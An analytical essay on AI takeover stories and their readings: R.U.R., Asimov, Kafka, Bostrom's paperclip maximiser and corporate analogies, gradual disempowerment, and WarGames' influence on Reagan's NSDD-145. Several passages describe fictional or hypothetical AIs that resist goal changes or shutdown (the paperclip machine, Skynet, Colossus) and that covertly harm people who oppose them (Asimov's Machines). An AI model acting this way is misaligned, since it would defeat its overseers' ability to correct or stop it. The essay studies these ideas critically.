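Readers who see a revolution in the play can point to its date, three years after the Bolsheviks took power. The Robots seize the telegraph, the railways and the ships, and in the English version they have a Central Committee. Kinyon compares Radius to Čapek's portrayals of communist leaders, because Radius talks about "we" while pursuing power for himself. But rebels usually want something for their followers, such as bread, land or a shorter working day, while these Robots order each other back to work. George Orwell took their return to work as the joke. In a passage of *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) that Hurst (2024) quotes in *Robots and Democracy*,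 he attacked the worship of mechanical progress for its own sake, which he found in propaganda about Soviet dams and tractors, and he thought the end of *R.U.R.* captured this worship well. (He misremembered the Robots as killing the last human being.) His reading explains the nine million spindles, though they would suit a satire on Ford's factories equally well.

The play's language links the Robots to slavery. Josef Čapek suggested the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some Robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her and says the council bought them. He wants to turn mankind into an aristocracy that lives off "millions of mechanical slaves". Kinyon reads Radius through the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which a master needs somebody to recognise him as one. Radius wants to be master over people,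 but by having them all killed he leaves nobody to be master of. The obvious objection to the slavery reading, which is also the managers' excuse, is that Robots have lost nothing because they never had families or freedom. Domin's typist, Sulla, makes no protest when he orders her dissection. But owners of human slaves made a similar excuse when they claimed that their slaves felt less pain than their owners did.

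The reading closest to Čapek's own statement is that the play shows human vanity being punished. Only this reading gives much importance to Old Rossum, who never wanted to sell anything. It also suits the ending, where love achieves what the laboratory couldn't. But it fits *Frankenstein* and nearly every other story about artificial life equally well, so it can't explain why *R.U.R.* is full of prices. The labour and slavery readings can, and they barely conflict with each other, since serfs were both workers and property.

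Čapek would not have accepted a reading of the play as a story about literal machines. In 1935, after hearing about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, he wrote an indignant newspaper column, published in English as Čapek (1996), *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He protested that his robots came from chemistry, not cogwheels, and refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people or rebel. The column is a late statement, and he was complaining about a popular misunderstanding, but it shows that he considered a revolt of actual machines to be nonsense.

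### Who gets to be the machine

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, argue that film-makers mostly portray robots as White, rather than as the people whom Europeans and Americans enslaved, even when the robots do the work of slaves. They find that humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock pictures and screen characters in the English-speaking world are overwhelmingly White, either in colour or in features and speech.

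Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why AI is portrayed as White. First, White designers and audiences treat Whiteness as the default. Second, they associate it with intelligence, professional work and power, which AI is supposed to have. Third, the old dream of a life of leisure needs servants, and White machines let White masters imagine that life without any people of colour, even as servants. In takeover stories, they claim, White audiences can't imagine being surpassed by machines that look like people they have been taught to think inferior, so the conquerors look like improved versions of the audience, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger in *The Terminator*.

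*R.U.R.* fits part of Cave and Dihal's argument surprisingly well. Sulla looks so much like Helena that Helena refuses to believe she is a Robot. Colour comes in later, when Domin thinks of using it to make Robots hate each other so that they are easier to manage. Canning's speech also fits, since he feared the freed slave's strength and assumed that the slave's reason was inferior. But counting White robots can't establish what White audiences are unable to imagine, because casting habits would produce much the same films. An experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, which Cave and Dihal cite, supports only the more modest point that people readily assign a race to a robot from its colour.

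### Asimov's faulty rules

Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories later drew some readers into robotics, was bored by the revolt. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that, because of Frankenstein and Rossum, writers had kept telling the same plot, in which robots destroy their maker. He answered the "Frankenstein complex" by arguing that knowledge has dangers but people can make it safer, as they did by putting handles on knives and banisters on stairs. He saw robots as tools and thought competent engineers would build in safeguards.

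Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in *Runaround* (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

The plots then came from the rules going wrong. In *Runaround*, two men on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because Speedy was expensive, his makers have strengthened the third law, which covers self-protection. As he approaches, his need to protect himself grows until it balances the weakly worded order, so he circles the pool at that distance, babbling. One of the men finally walks out into the deadly heat, and the first law makes Speedy rescue him. The failure comes from how engineers weighted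 two sensible rules, not from rebellion.

Asimov's change nearly removes the question of who owns the robots. It comes up once in *Runaround*, when some older robots insist on saying "Master" and one of the men explains that the manufacturer built "good, healthy slave complexes" into them to calm the public. Rules that make robots obey also don't rule out a takeover. In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the Machines that coordinate the world economy end up governing the world by doing exactly what their designers asked. They have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so the first law requires them to quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them.

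### Frankenstein or Kafka

Asimov clearly separated the machine from the people giving it orders. Dishon's *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) proposes dropping that separation for generative AI and using Franz Kafka's *The Trial* (1925) instead of *Frankenstein* as a way to think about it. In Kafka's novel, officers who don't know the charge arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday. He spends a year trying to understand the court, and then two men execute him.

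Dishon contrasts Victor's creature, a separate being with human wants, with the court, which has no aims that anyone can identify and often seems to echo K.'s own thoughts. For example, K. invents a joiner called Lanz as an excuse to knock on doors, and a woman tells him to come in, because this is the courtroom. The relationships also differ, since Victor's troubles follow from the moment he creates the creature, while K.'s dealings with the court have no clear beginning and continue without progress.

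The biggest change is in the idea of control. In *Frankenstein*, control is a contest in which the maker loses whatever power the creature gains. In *The Trial*, K. makes choices throughout, but they only bring him closer to his death. A priest tells him about a man who waits all his life at a door to the law and learns as he is dying that the door was meant only for him. Dishon thinks generative AI is similarly personal and out of reach. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint and gets ten drafts in her own style. She has more to choose from than she had with a blank page, and she may well be pleased, but the system has determined what all ten drafts have in common without defeating her in any struggle.

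The choice of novel affects what people would do about AI. Dishon associates calls to halt AI development with *Frankenstein*, because they treat the creation of the machine as the point after which it is too late. If *The Trial* is the better model, there is no such point, and people should watch how they and the systems adjust to each other over years of ordinary use. That seems right for a writing tool. It is less convincing for a system that can act without asking, for example by moving money or deleting files, because then it matters a great deal whether somebody can stop it. Choosing a different novel can't show that such a system is harmless. Dishon also admits that the contrast between the novels is less sharp than he makes it, since Shelley's creature doesn't set out to dominate anyone.

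Neither novel gives the artificial thing an owner. Victor works alone and has nothing to sell, and nobody can say who owns Kafka's court. A chatbot belongs to a company that trains it and can change how it behaves. *R.U.R.* is the more useful model on this point, because when Helena asks why the factory keeps making Robots, Gall can tell her who is ordering them and that the shareholders refuse to cut production.

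## The corporation as a runaway machine

The company in *R.U.R.* loses control of the machines it sells. In December 2017 two science-fiction writers, both responding to a very short story about paperclips, argued that companies are already runaway machines. One of them added that technologists who fear AI are unknowingly describing their own companies.

### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have human motives. He suggested that its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and that it would then resist any attempt to give it a different goal. Later in the paper, he turned the example into a story in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in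 designing the machine's goals, and it converts first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

The paperclip maximizer is an AI takeover story without characters or dialogue. The machine doesn't hate anyone, but it uses whatever is there, including what people need to live. Few readers have strong feelings about paperclips, so they can't easily blame the disaster on a wicked goal, as they could if the machine were trying to win a war.

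Bostrom argued that even a very clever machine would keep a silly goal, because it would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had. A machine devoted to making paperclips would reject a switch to promoting human happiness, since it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom presented this as good news, because a machine with a friendly goal would keep that goal too. He admitted that the reasoning may not apply to people, who often have no single top goal. He ended the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help them survive other dangers.

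### Two novelists reply

In Elon Musk's 2017 version of the story, an AI with the job of picking strawberries keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the earth with strawberry fields. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, replied that every technology start-up would like to do much the same, by growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly.

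Chiang thinks the most important similarity between companies and the strawberry machine is that both lack "insight", the psychologists' word for recognising one's own condition. Most adults can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The machine can't, and Chiang thinks companies are just as bad at it. The people in charge are able to step back, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He gives the example of Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

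Chiang writes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". In his view, billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect an AI to stop at nothing because that was how they behaved. He thinks their fears are sincere but come from an inability to see moderation as a virtue, and are not evidence of a real threat. He later made a broader claim in a conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. He said that most fears of technology are fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us".

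The novelist Charles Stross (2017) gave his version in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, in the same month as Chiang's essay. He said that people invented AI some time between 1553 and 1844, meaning "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". (In 1844 a British law let anyone register a company as a legal person separate from its members.) He borrowed the term "instrumental convergence" from the literature on AI risk, where it means that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones. He argued that companies all end up maximising revenue, whether they make electric cars, brew beer or sell life insurance, because a company without revenue goes bust or gets taken over by a bigger one.

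Stross's largest example is the car. He describes carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as a paperclip-maximising ecosystem, which kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. The death toll shows how much harm people will put up with, but it isn't evidence that anything is being maximised, since drivers also want to get to work. Stross grants that cars are fast and comfortable, and that regulators have made them much safer.

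Stross had already used the idea in his novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which the descendants of automated trading systems become so good at economics that they drive humanity out of the inner solar system. The talk also seems to have spread. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), a post on an education researcher's blog, describes it as a piece that makes a reader rethink. This is one reader's anecdote, and the talk that changed his mind was about a thought experiment and contained hardly any story.

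### Machines made of people

The comparison is much older than 2017. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener called government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He warned that people who hand their decisions to a machine, whether of metal or flesh, won't get the right answers unless they ask the right questions. He compared them to someone granted three wishes in a fairy tale. He treated companies and computers as two cases of the same danger and didn't claim that fear of one was really fear of the other.

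Wiener's list includes armies and government bureaus, which does not fit well with the claim that fear of AI is fear of capitalism. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, develops this point in *The Handover* (2023). He begins with the state, which Thomas Hobbes described in *Leviathan* (1651) as an "artificial man", built by people to be stronger than they are. Runciman argues that modern states and companies are artificial agents that act on a superhuman scale, have no conscience, and keep working whoever staffs them. He says they have helped to make people richer and more than double life expectancy, but could also kill everyone. He had already presented the comparison in *States, corporations, thinking machines*, a talk at an AI research conference in the same year as Chiang's essay and Stross's talk.

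Runciman sees limits to the likeness. He points out that a thing can act without thinking, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. Hobbes's state can act but is no cleverer than the people in it, whereas the machine in the paperclip story has to both act and think extremely well.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi added markets to the list. In a 2023 essay for The Economist, they called AI a "familiar-looking monster". They argued that markets and bureaucracies are also vast impersonal systems that condense what millions of people know into something usable, such as a price or a category on a form, and that people have lived with them for centuries. In *Science* in 2025, with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they treated large AI models as the latest technology of this kind, after writing and print. Chiang says that technologists have mistaken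 a company for an AI, whereas Farrell and Shalizi say that an AI model actually belongs in the same family as a market.

If a ministry, an army and a market all share these features with a company, then reading the paperclip machine as a company requires a detail that fits a company better than the others. But nobody in the story buys the paperclips. A company needs sales, so one that tried to cover the earth with paperclips would have gone bankrupt long before it finished. The detail better fits a government plan that counts output regardless of demand, or an actual machine with a badly written goal. Bostrom clearly meant an actual machine. His paper describing it says that corporations are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do many things worse than one person would. His intention doesn't refute Chiang's claim that technologists made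 the resemblance unconsciously, though it is hard to imagine what would.

### The likeness tested on a bank

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, shows where the likeness between a corporation and a runaway machine holds. For years, its managers judged branches by how many products, such as current accounts and credit cards, each household held. The average was about six and the target was eight, with the slogan "eight is great". Branch staff had sales quotas, and many met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. A review for the bank in 2017 put the possible total of such accounts at 3.5 million.

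Managers wanted customers to trust the bank with more of their money, and the number of products had once been a fair sign of that trust. Staff kept trying to raise the number after it had stopped being one. Bostrom's programmers make the same kind of mistake when they give a machine a goal that isn't quite what they want.

But the people opening the accounts wanted to keep their jobs rather than to open more accounts, so they gave their managers false numbers. Bostrom's machine is meant to make paperclips, and fake ones wouldn't serve that goal. Most of the fake accounts earned no fees, so the bank wasn't maximising revenue in the way Stross describes. The target wasn't really fixed either, because the bank dropped its product sales goals within weeks of the scandal in September 2016. Stross concedes something similar when he says that companies, unlike the paperclip machine, have several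 agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

**The corporation has no conscience.** Over about five years the bank dismissed some 5,300 people for this kind of misconduct but kept the quotas that had driven them to it. Many employees did have a conscience, and some who called the bank's ethics line said they lost their jobs for it. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives a milder example, in which the people at Facebook know that users enjoy meaningful relationships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

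Conscience also led current and former employees to tell the Los Angeles Times about the accounts, which became public when the paper published the story in December 2013. A paperclip maximiser has no employees who could expose what it is doing.

A corporation can outlast the people in it. Wells Fargo dates from 1852, and it carried on after its chief executive left, a month after the scandal broke. Stross compares staff to the cells of a body, which the body replaces as they fail, and says that even chief executives are dispensable.

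Companies do die, though, and fairly often. Stross says that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. A company can also leave the index by merging or shrinking, so the figure may exaggerate how quickly companies die. Runciman writes in *The Handover* that all states and companies must die eventually, although the publisher advertises the book with the claim that they "need never die". The paperclip story has no equivalent of bankruptcy, which stops a company without anybody having to overpower it.

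**Resistance to being stopped.** The bank's first large fine came nearly three years after the newspaper report. It was $185 million, about three days' profit at the time, although the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion in 2020. Stross describes two ways companies escape control. One is regulatory capture, in which regulators drawn from an industry keep helping their former colleagues. The other is delay. Uber had been trading for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Some of this persistence comes from momentum rather than scheming, as when a German company kept making petrol from coal.

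Still, the authorities did stop Wells Fargo. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forbade it to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its management. Unlike Bostrom's machine, which "would resist with all its might", the bank complied for the seven years the limit lasted, until June 2025.

### What a likeness can prove

The bank operated under limits that the paperclip machine lacks. It could act only as fast as people could, needed thousands of them to open the accounts, and was subject to the law. So even if companies and AI were very similar, that would be a poor reason to relax about AI. If organisations with those limits can do serious harm while pursuing a numerical target, a more capable system without them ought to be more worrying.

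Alexander accepts the likeness. He thinks it arises because companies and the imagined AIs are both "non-human optimizers", systems that push relentlessly towards one goal and ignore everything else people value. But he objects to using the likeness as evidence that the AIs will never exist. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build a power plant that uses fusion.

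Alexander is harder on Chiang's diagnosis, which in effect accuses technologists of projection, or attributing their own faults to others. He says he is very reluctant to assume projection in patients he doesn't know well, because amateurs so often use the idea to dismiss real problems. For example, a woman says her husband hates their children, and a clever friend suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander also shows that the same reasoning can be applied to any belief, with the deliberately absurd example that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the university's money.

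His objection that the worry didn't begin in Silicon Valley is easier to check. Bostrom was at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other writer Alexander credits, was as far as he knows living in Chicago. The technology billionaires took up the worry later. Chiang could reply that projection explains why the billionaires found the story convincing, not where it came from. But then the most aggressive founders should be the most frightened, and Chiang himself describes Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, as "pretty complacent" about AI, though the company's motto was once "Move fast and break things".

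Explaining why somebody has a fear doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, which weakens Chiang's essay as an argument about AI. But much of the essay is about companies, and that argument is stronger. In 2017 he was worried about the power that Google, Facebook and Amazon already had. He also suspected that people would rather think about how to make an AI friendly than about how to regulate an industry, because it is more fun. That could be true even if AI turns out to be as dangerous as Musk says.

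### AI as the company's consultant

In 2017 Chiang read the frightening AI as a portrait of a company. In his 2023 New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, he compared AI instead to a management consultancy that companies hire. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who recommended the essay in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), quotes its main question, which is how to keep AI from working as "capital's willing executioners". A former McKinsey employee coined the phrase. Managers who want to dismiss people can hire consultants and then say they were only following expert advice. Chiang argues that a company can likewise blame "the algorithm" for a decision, even though the company commissioned it.

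In this version, the machine can do harm without escaping. Chiang imagines an AI that obeys perfectly and repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions. It could still do as much harm as McKinsey, because the harm comes from the instructions. Building a kinder AI wouldn't help much, since most companies would choose an AI that did more for their shareholders, just as they would pass over a consultancy that gave only public-spirited advice.

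Chiang also rejects the moral that Wiener and many others have drawn from stories about wishes. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and writers on AI often take this as a lesson in wording a request carefully. Chiang says the story is about greed, and that Midas would have been wrong to want so much gold however he phrased the wish. He thinks the doomsday to fear is companies using AI to destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholders. In the passage that *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) reprints, he goes on to say that capitalism will do whatever it takes to stop people from turning it off.

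That last line is a loose figure of speech, as the example of the bank shows. A court or a central bank can restrain a company, but capitalism has no board of directors to receive such an order and no plan for resisting one. The argument about consultants doesn't depend on that line, and it is compatible with Bostrom's, since people could lose control of some machines while others faithfully carry out bad orders.

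### Companies that no longer need people

Runciman sees a danger beyond bad orders. States and companies, he writes, have always depended at least partly on the people who make them up, and thinking machines may change that. If they do, the limits that held Wells Fargo back would be temporary.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this into a full argument. Economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can run without people. An employer needs workers who are fit to work, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep them reasonably content. Once AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, every organisation has a reason to replace people, and any that refuses will struggle to compete. People then lose the influence that came from being needed. Kulveit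 and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity never recovers, even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic risk as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they eventually can't afford what they need to survive. No single system causes this, so switching one off wouldn't stop it. The paper concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

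Suppose Wells Fargo had given its eight-product target to software instead of branch staff. With no job at risk, the software might have been less likely to cheat, although a badly set target could still have led it to open the same fake accounts. It could have opened them in days instead of years, and far fewer employees would have been around to tell a reporter. The law would still have applied, and the Federal Reserve can limit the assets of a bank with no staff as easily as those of a bank with 250,000 employees, as long as Fed officials can work out what the bank is doing. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments are vulnerable to the same process, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to protect them from a bank.

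How much of this is likely depends on how completely AI can replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while machines still couldn't do some necessary jobs, the people who could do them would have more bargaining power than before, at least for a while. Software, like the Robots in *R.U.R.*, has no use for wages, which raises the question of who would buy the goods. A company that replaces its workers loses no sales as long as other companies keep paying theirs. If all companies replace their workers, most of their customers will have no wages to spend. Companies could sell to their owners and to each other instead, but then the economy would serve very few people.

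## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and two American presidents

Norbert Wiener's list of machines made of people included armies as well as corporations. Three Cold War takeover stories put a computer in command of an army's nuclear weapons: *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that became a film in 1970, *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984). The claim that *WarGames* changed a government's policy is unusually well documented. President Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983, and fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security.

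### Computers in command of the missiles

In the film of *Colossus*, the American president hands control of the country's missiles to a computer because it can't panic or lose its temper. Charles Forbin, who designed the computer, has sealed it inside a mountain where nobody can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two computers demand to be linked. When their governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile. After that they work together, and Colossus rules by threatening to fire more.

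The story makes good sense as a story about deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by promising to answer it with a devastating one. The promise works only if the enemy believes it, and the enemy has reason to doubt it, because leaders whose country is already in ruins gain nothing by killing millions more people. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that doubt only if nobody can call it off, which is why Forbin has to seal Colossus in. Colossus controls its makers without soldiers or robots, using the same missiles and threat that they had aimed at the Soviet Union. Deterrence also explains why the two computers cooperate so quickly, since they have the same job. It doesn't explain the ending, in which Colossus promises to abolish famine and disease.

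*WarGames* begins with two Air Force officers in a missile silo who are ordered to launch, and one of them can't bring himself to do it. The order turns out to be a test, which about a fifth of the missile commanders have failed, so officials replace the commanders with WOPR, a computer that continually simulates nuclear wars. WOPR is the officer a nuclear command would like to have, one who always obeys an order to launch, much as the Robots in *R.U.R.* are the workers an employer would like to have.

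David, a teenager hunting for unreleased computer games, dials into WOPR and picks "Global Thermonuclear War". WOPR plays in earnest, and the commanders at NORAD, the headquarters for North America's air defence, see nonexistent Soviet missiles on their screens. *Is this a game, or is it real?* argues that the whole film depends on the loss of the distinction between images on a screen and events in the world. That fits a reading of the film as a story about military organisation, since NORAD has rehearsed a war so thoroughly that its staff can't tell the rehearsal from the real thing.

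The film's moral about deterrence is explicit. David gets WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself, which teaches the computer "the futility of nuclear war", as *WarGames and Dialing-In* puts it. In *Falken's Maze*, Grasso (2016) connects the film with both game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and American anxiety about the Cold War under Reagan. Leaders were anxious too. In June 1983, the month the film opened, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov warned an American envoy about nuclear war through "miscalculation", according to the National Security Archive (2013).

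The writers also had a more literal message. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, describes it as "don't get humans out of the loop". When the two toured NORAD, General James Hartinger complained to them that the Pentagon kept trying to take humans out of the loop to save time. Lasker was speaking decades later, but the scene in the silo has no other obvious purpose. For most of the film, WOPR is a computer with too much authority, and it comes to stand for deterrence only near the end.

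Skynet gets only a few lines in *The Terminator*. A soldier from the future explains that the military trusted its defence computers with everything and that they decided to exterminate humanity. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds the detail that best supports a reading about deterrence. When its operators try to switch Skynet off, it fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Skynet uses mutual destruction, the threat that was supposed to keep both countries safe, against its owners. But this is all backstory, and deterrence doesn't explain the main plot of the first film, in which a killer with a metal skeleton hunts a waitress through Los Angeles.

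A viewer could leave *WarGames* worried about hackers, about computers that can launch missiles, or about nuclear weapons in general. The directive Reagan signed dealt only with the kind of danger hackers pose.

### The screening and the question

Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when he served hors d'oeuvres at his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the film opened, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, and the next day he called her office and arranged a screening. The Reagan Library lists *War Games* as shown at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release.

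The Library's list also shows why timing alone is weak evidence of a film's influence. Reagan watched hundreds of films in eight years, so some were bound to come before a related decision. On 7 June 1986 he watched *Short Circuit*, in which a military robot escapes from its makers, and nobody credits that film with prompting a directive. *WarGames* is different because Reagan kept talking about it.

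*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Reagan's diary, which the Reagan Foundation publishes, confirms that he met congressional leaders that day to discuss arms negotiations, but the account of the exchange itself comes from Kaplan's research.

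Reagan's question was ambiguous. "Something like this" could mean a teenager breaking into a military computer, or a computer nearly starting a war. The question went to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham answered it as a question about break-ins because he knew that the NSA had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that the Soviets and Chinese could someday do the same to American ones.

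Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, described *WarGames* in The Washington Times (2018) as a story about an Air Force computer that "goes haywire". He didn't mention the hacking, and said that Reagan worried about missiles going off by accident. Kaplan interprets Reagan's question as being about break-ins. If Reagan was instead asking about accidental launches, the alarming answer he got was to a different question. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) quotes Kaplan's interpretation as Reagan's own words.

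### The engineer behind the film and the answer

Latham could reply within a week because a few specialists had worried about the problem for years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, wrote a paper about the risks of putting computers on networks. He thought a computer was easy to secure while it sat alone in a locked room, but once people could reach it from outside, anyone with the right skills could get in and move around freely. Kaplan reports that the warning went unheeded for decades.

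Lasker and Parkes consulted Ware because they doubted their own plot. Their hero was to find NORAD's computer by having his own machine dial one telephone number after another, but they suspected that the military kept its computers off the public lines. Ware, who had helped design the software for the real NORAD computer, told them that this was the rule, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open.

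Ware and Latham were old friends, and Latham had learned about the danger from Ware early on. Ware had assured the film's writers that their plot was plausible, and the official answer that it was plausible drew on what he had taught Latham. The film added nothing to what Ware had written sixteen years earlier, but it prompted a president to ask whether such a thing could happen.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this sort of thing "the WarGames effect". In his examples, experts use a film to alarm people who have ignored their reports. The scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted people to stop giggling at the idea of an asteroid hitting the earth. Ware fits the label only loosely, since the writers came to him and neither account suggests that he hoped to reach the White House through them.

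### What was already under way

The directive's predecessor was PD-24, a directive on protecting telecommunications that Jimmy Carter's administration issued in November 1977. The CIA compared the two texts and noted that PD-24 did not specifically address computers. In the summer of 1983 Ken deGraffenreid, a member of the National Security Council's staff, put together a small group to rewrite PD-24. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA.

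The papers attached to the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) include a note of 7 September warning a senior official that adding computers "significantly changes" the scope of the policy. Neither the note nor the draft mentions the film. Kaplan writes that Reagan's question "set off" the memos and studies that led to the directive. The dates fit that account, but they fit equally well if the NSA was revising a six-year-old policy that it would have revised anyway, perhaps using the president's question as an argument for adding computers.

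Others were pushing in the same direction. In October 1983 the GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* that the government needed a comprehensive policy. The following April, a House subcommittee published a report on computer security and privacy, which the GAO later cited in testimony about the directive.

On 10 June, two days after Reagan questioned Vessey, the National Security Council met to discuss the security of nuclear installations. In his diary entry on the meeting, also published by the Reagan Foundation, Reagan connects the subject with a congressman, John Dingell, who had been "trying for headlines" on it. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that *WarGames* prompted the discussion.

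The dispute over the drafts is the best evidence that the film had little effect on the directive's contents. The CIA objected that the new policy would give the NSA's director power over other agencies' computers, and its deputy director got computers removed from the draft. Then, on 6 February 1984, CIA staff learned that the NSA had written another version containing "all the things we were against". If Reagan had been insisting since June that the directive cover computers, the CIA could hardly have removed them. He may have lost interest or never heard about the dispute, but either way, agencies protecting their own authority did most to shape the text.

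Reagan signed the directive, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. Its text, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (The White House, 1984), warns that computers and telecommunications are "highly susceptible to interception" and that foreign nations already exploit them extensively. It sets up a steering group of senior officials and a committee to write detailed rules, puts the NSA's director in charge of daily work, and continues programmes begun under an earlier directive, PD-24. It defines automated information systems broadly enough to include word processors, but it does not cover who may launch a missile or how much a computer may decide without a person.

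David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers largely modelled David, the hero of *WarGames*, told MEL Magazine that the authorities put more people "in the loop" after Reagan saw the film. Nothing in the policy directive NSDD-145 supports his claim, and the directive doesn't reflect the machine's part of the plot, which is what makes the film a takeover story.

Some version of NSDD-145 would probably have been issued without the film, because the NSA wanted one and computers were spreading fast. Reagan's question may well have made it happen sooner, and it certainly brought the subject to a level of government that Ware had never reached. But every provision has an obvious source in the older policy or in what the agencies wanted, so the film isn't needed to explain any of them.

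Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, did not want an eavesdropping agency supervising American computers, and he got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive. The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee was formed, although MEL Magazine says privacy concerns like his prevented it. *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* is the committee's guidance on securing office computers. The steering group also issued a policy on sensitive but unclassified information in October 1986. According to a letter from the National Security Council (1992), the first President Bush signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990.

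### Film clips in Congress

Congress used *WarGames* more openly than the White House did. Film Comment's *Hollywood Versus the Internet* notes that lawmakers watched clips while they considered bills against hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that some of them described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking in 1984 as part of a larger crime bill, and they led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

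This Cage Is Worms' *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (2016) quotes the media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who found that few Americans had modems in the early 1980s, so most learned about computer networks from films and the news before they used one. Schulte also found that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the "WarGames Scenario" could happen, the same question Reagan asked.

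Lawmakers also had a real case to respond to. A few months after the film opened, the FBI caught some young hackers from Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s. They had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and at a cancer hospital in New York. SPO Learning Lab's *WarGames When Hacking Went Mainstream* points out that they had been hacking well before the film came out, though news reports said they were imitating it. So the 414s alone might have been enough to get the law passed. In framing terms, *WarGames* gave journalists a storyline, and they fitted the 414s into it even though the dates didn't match.

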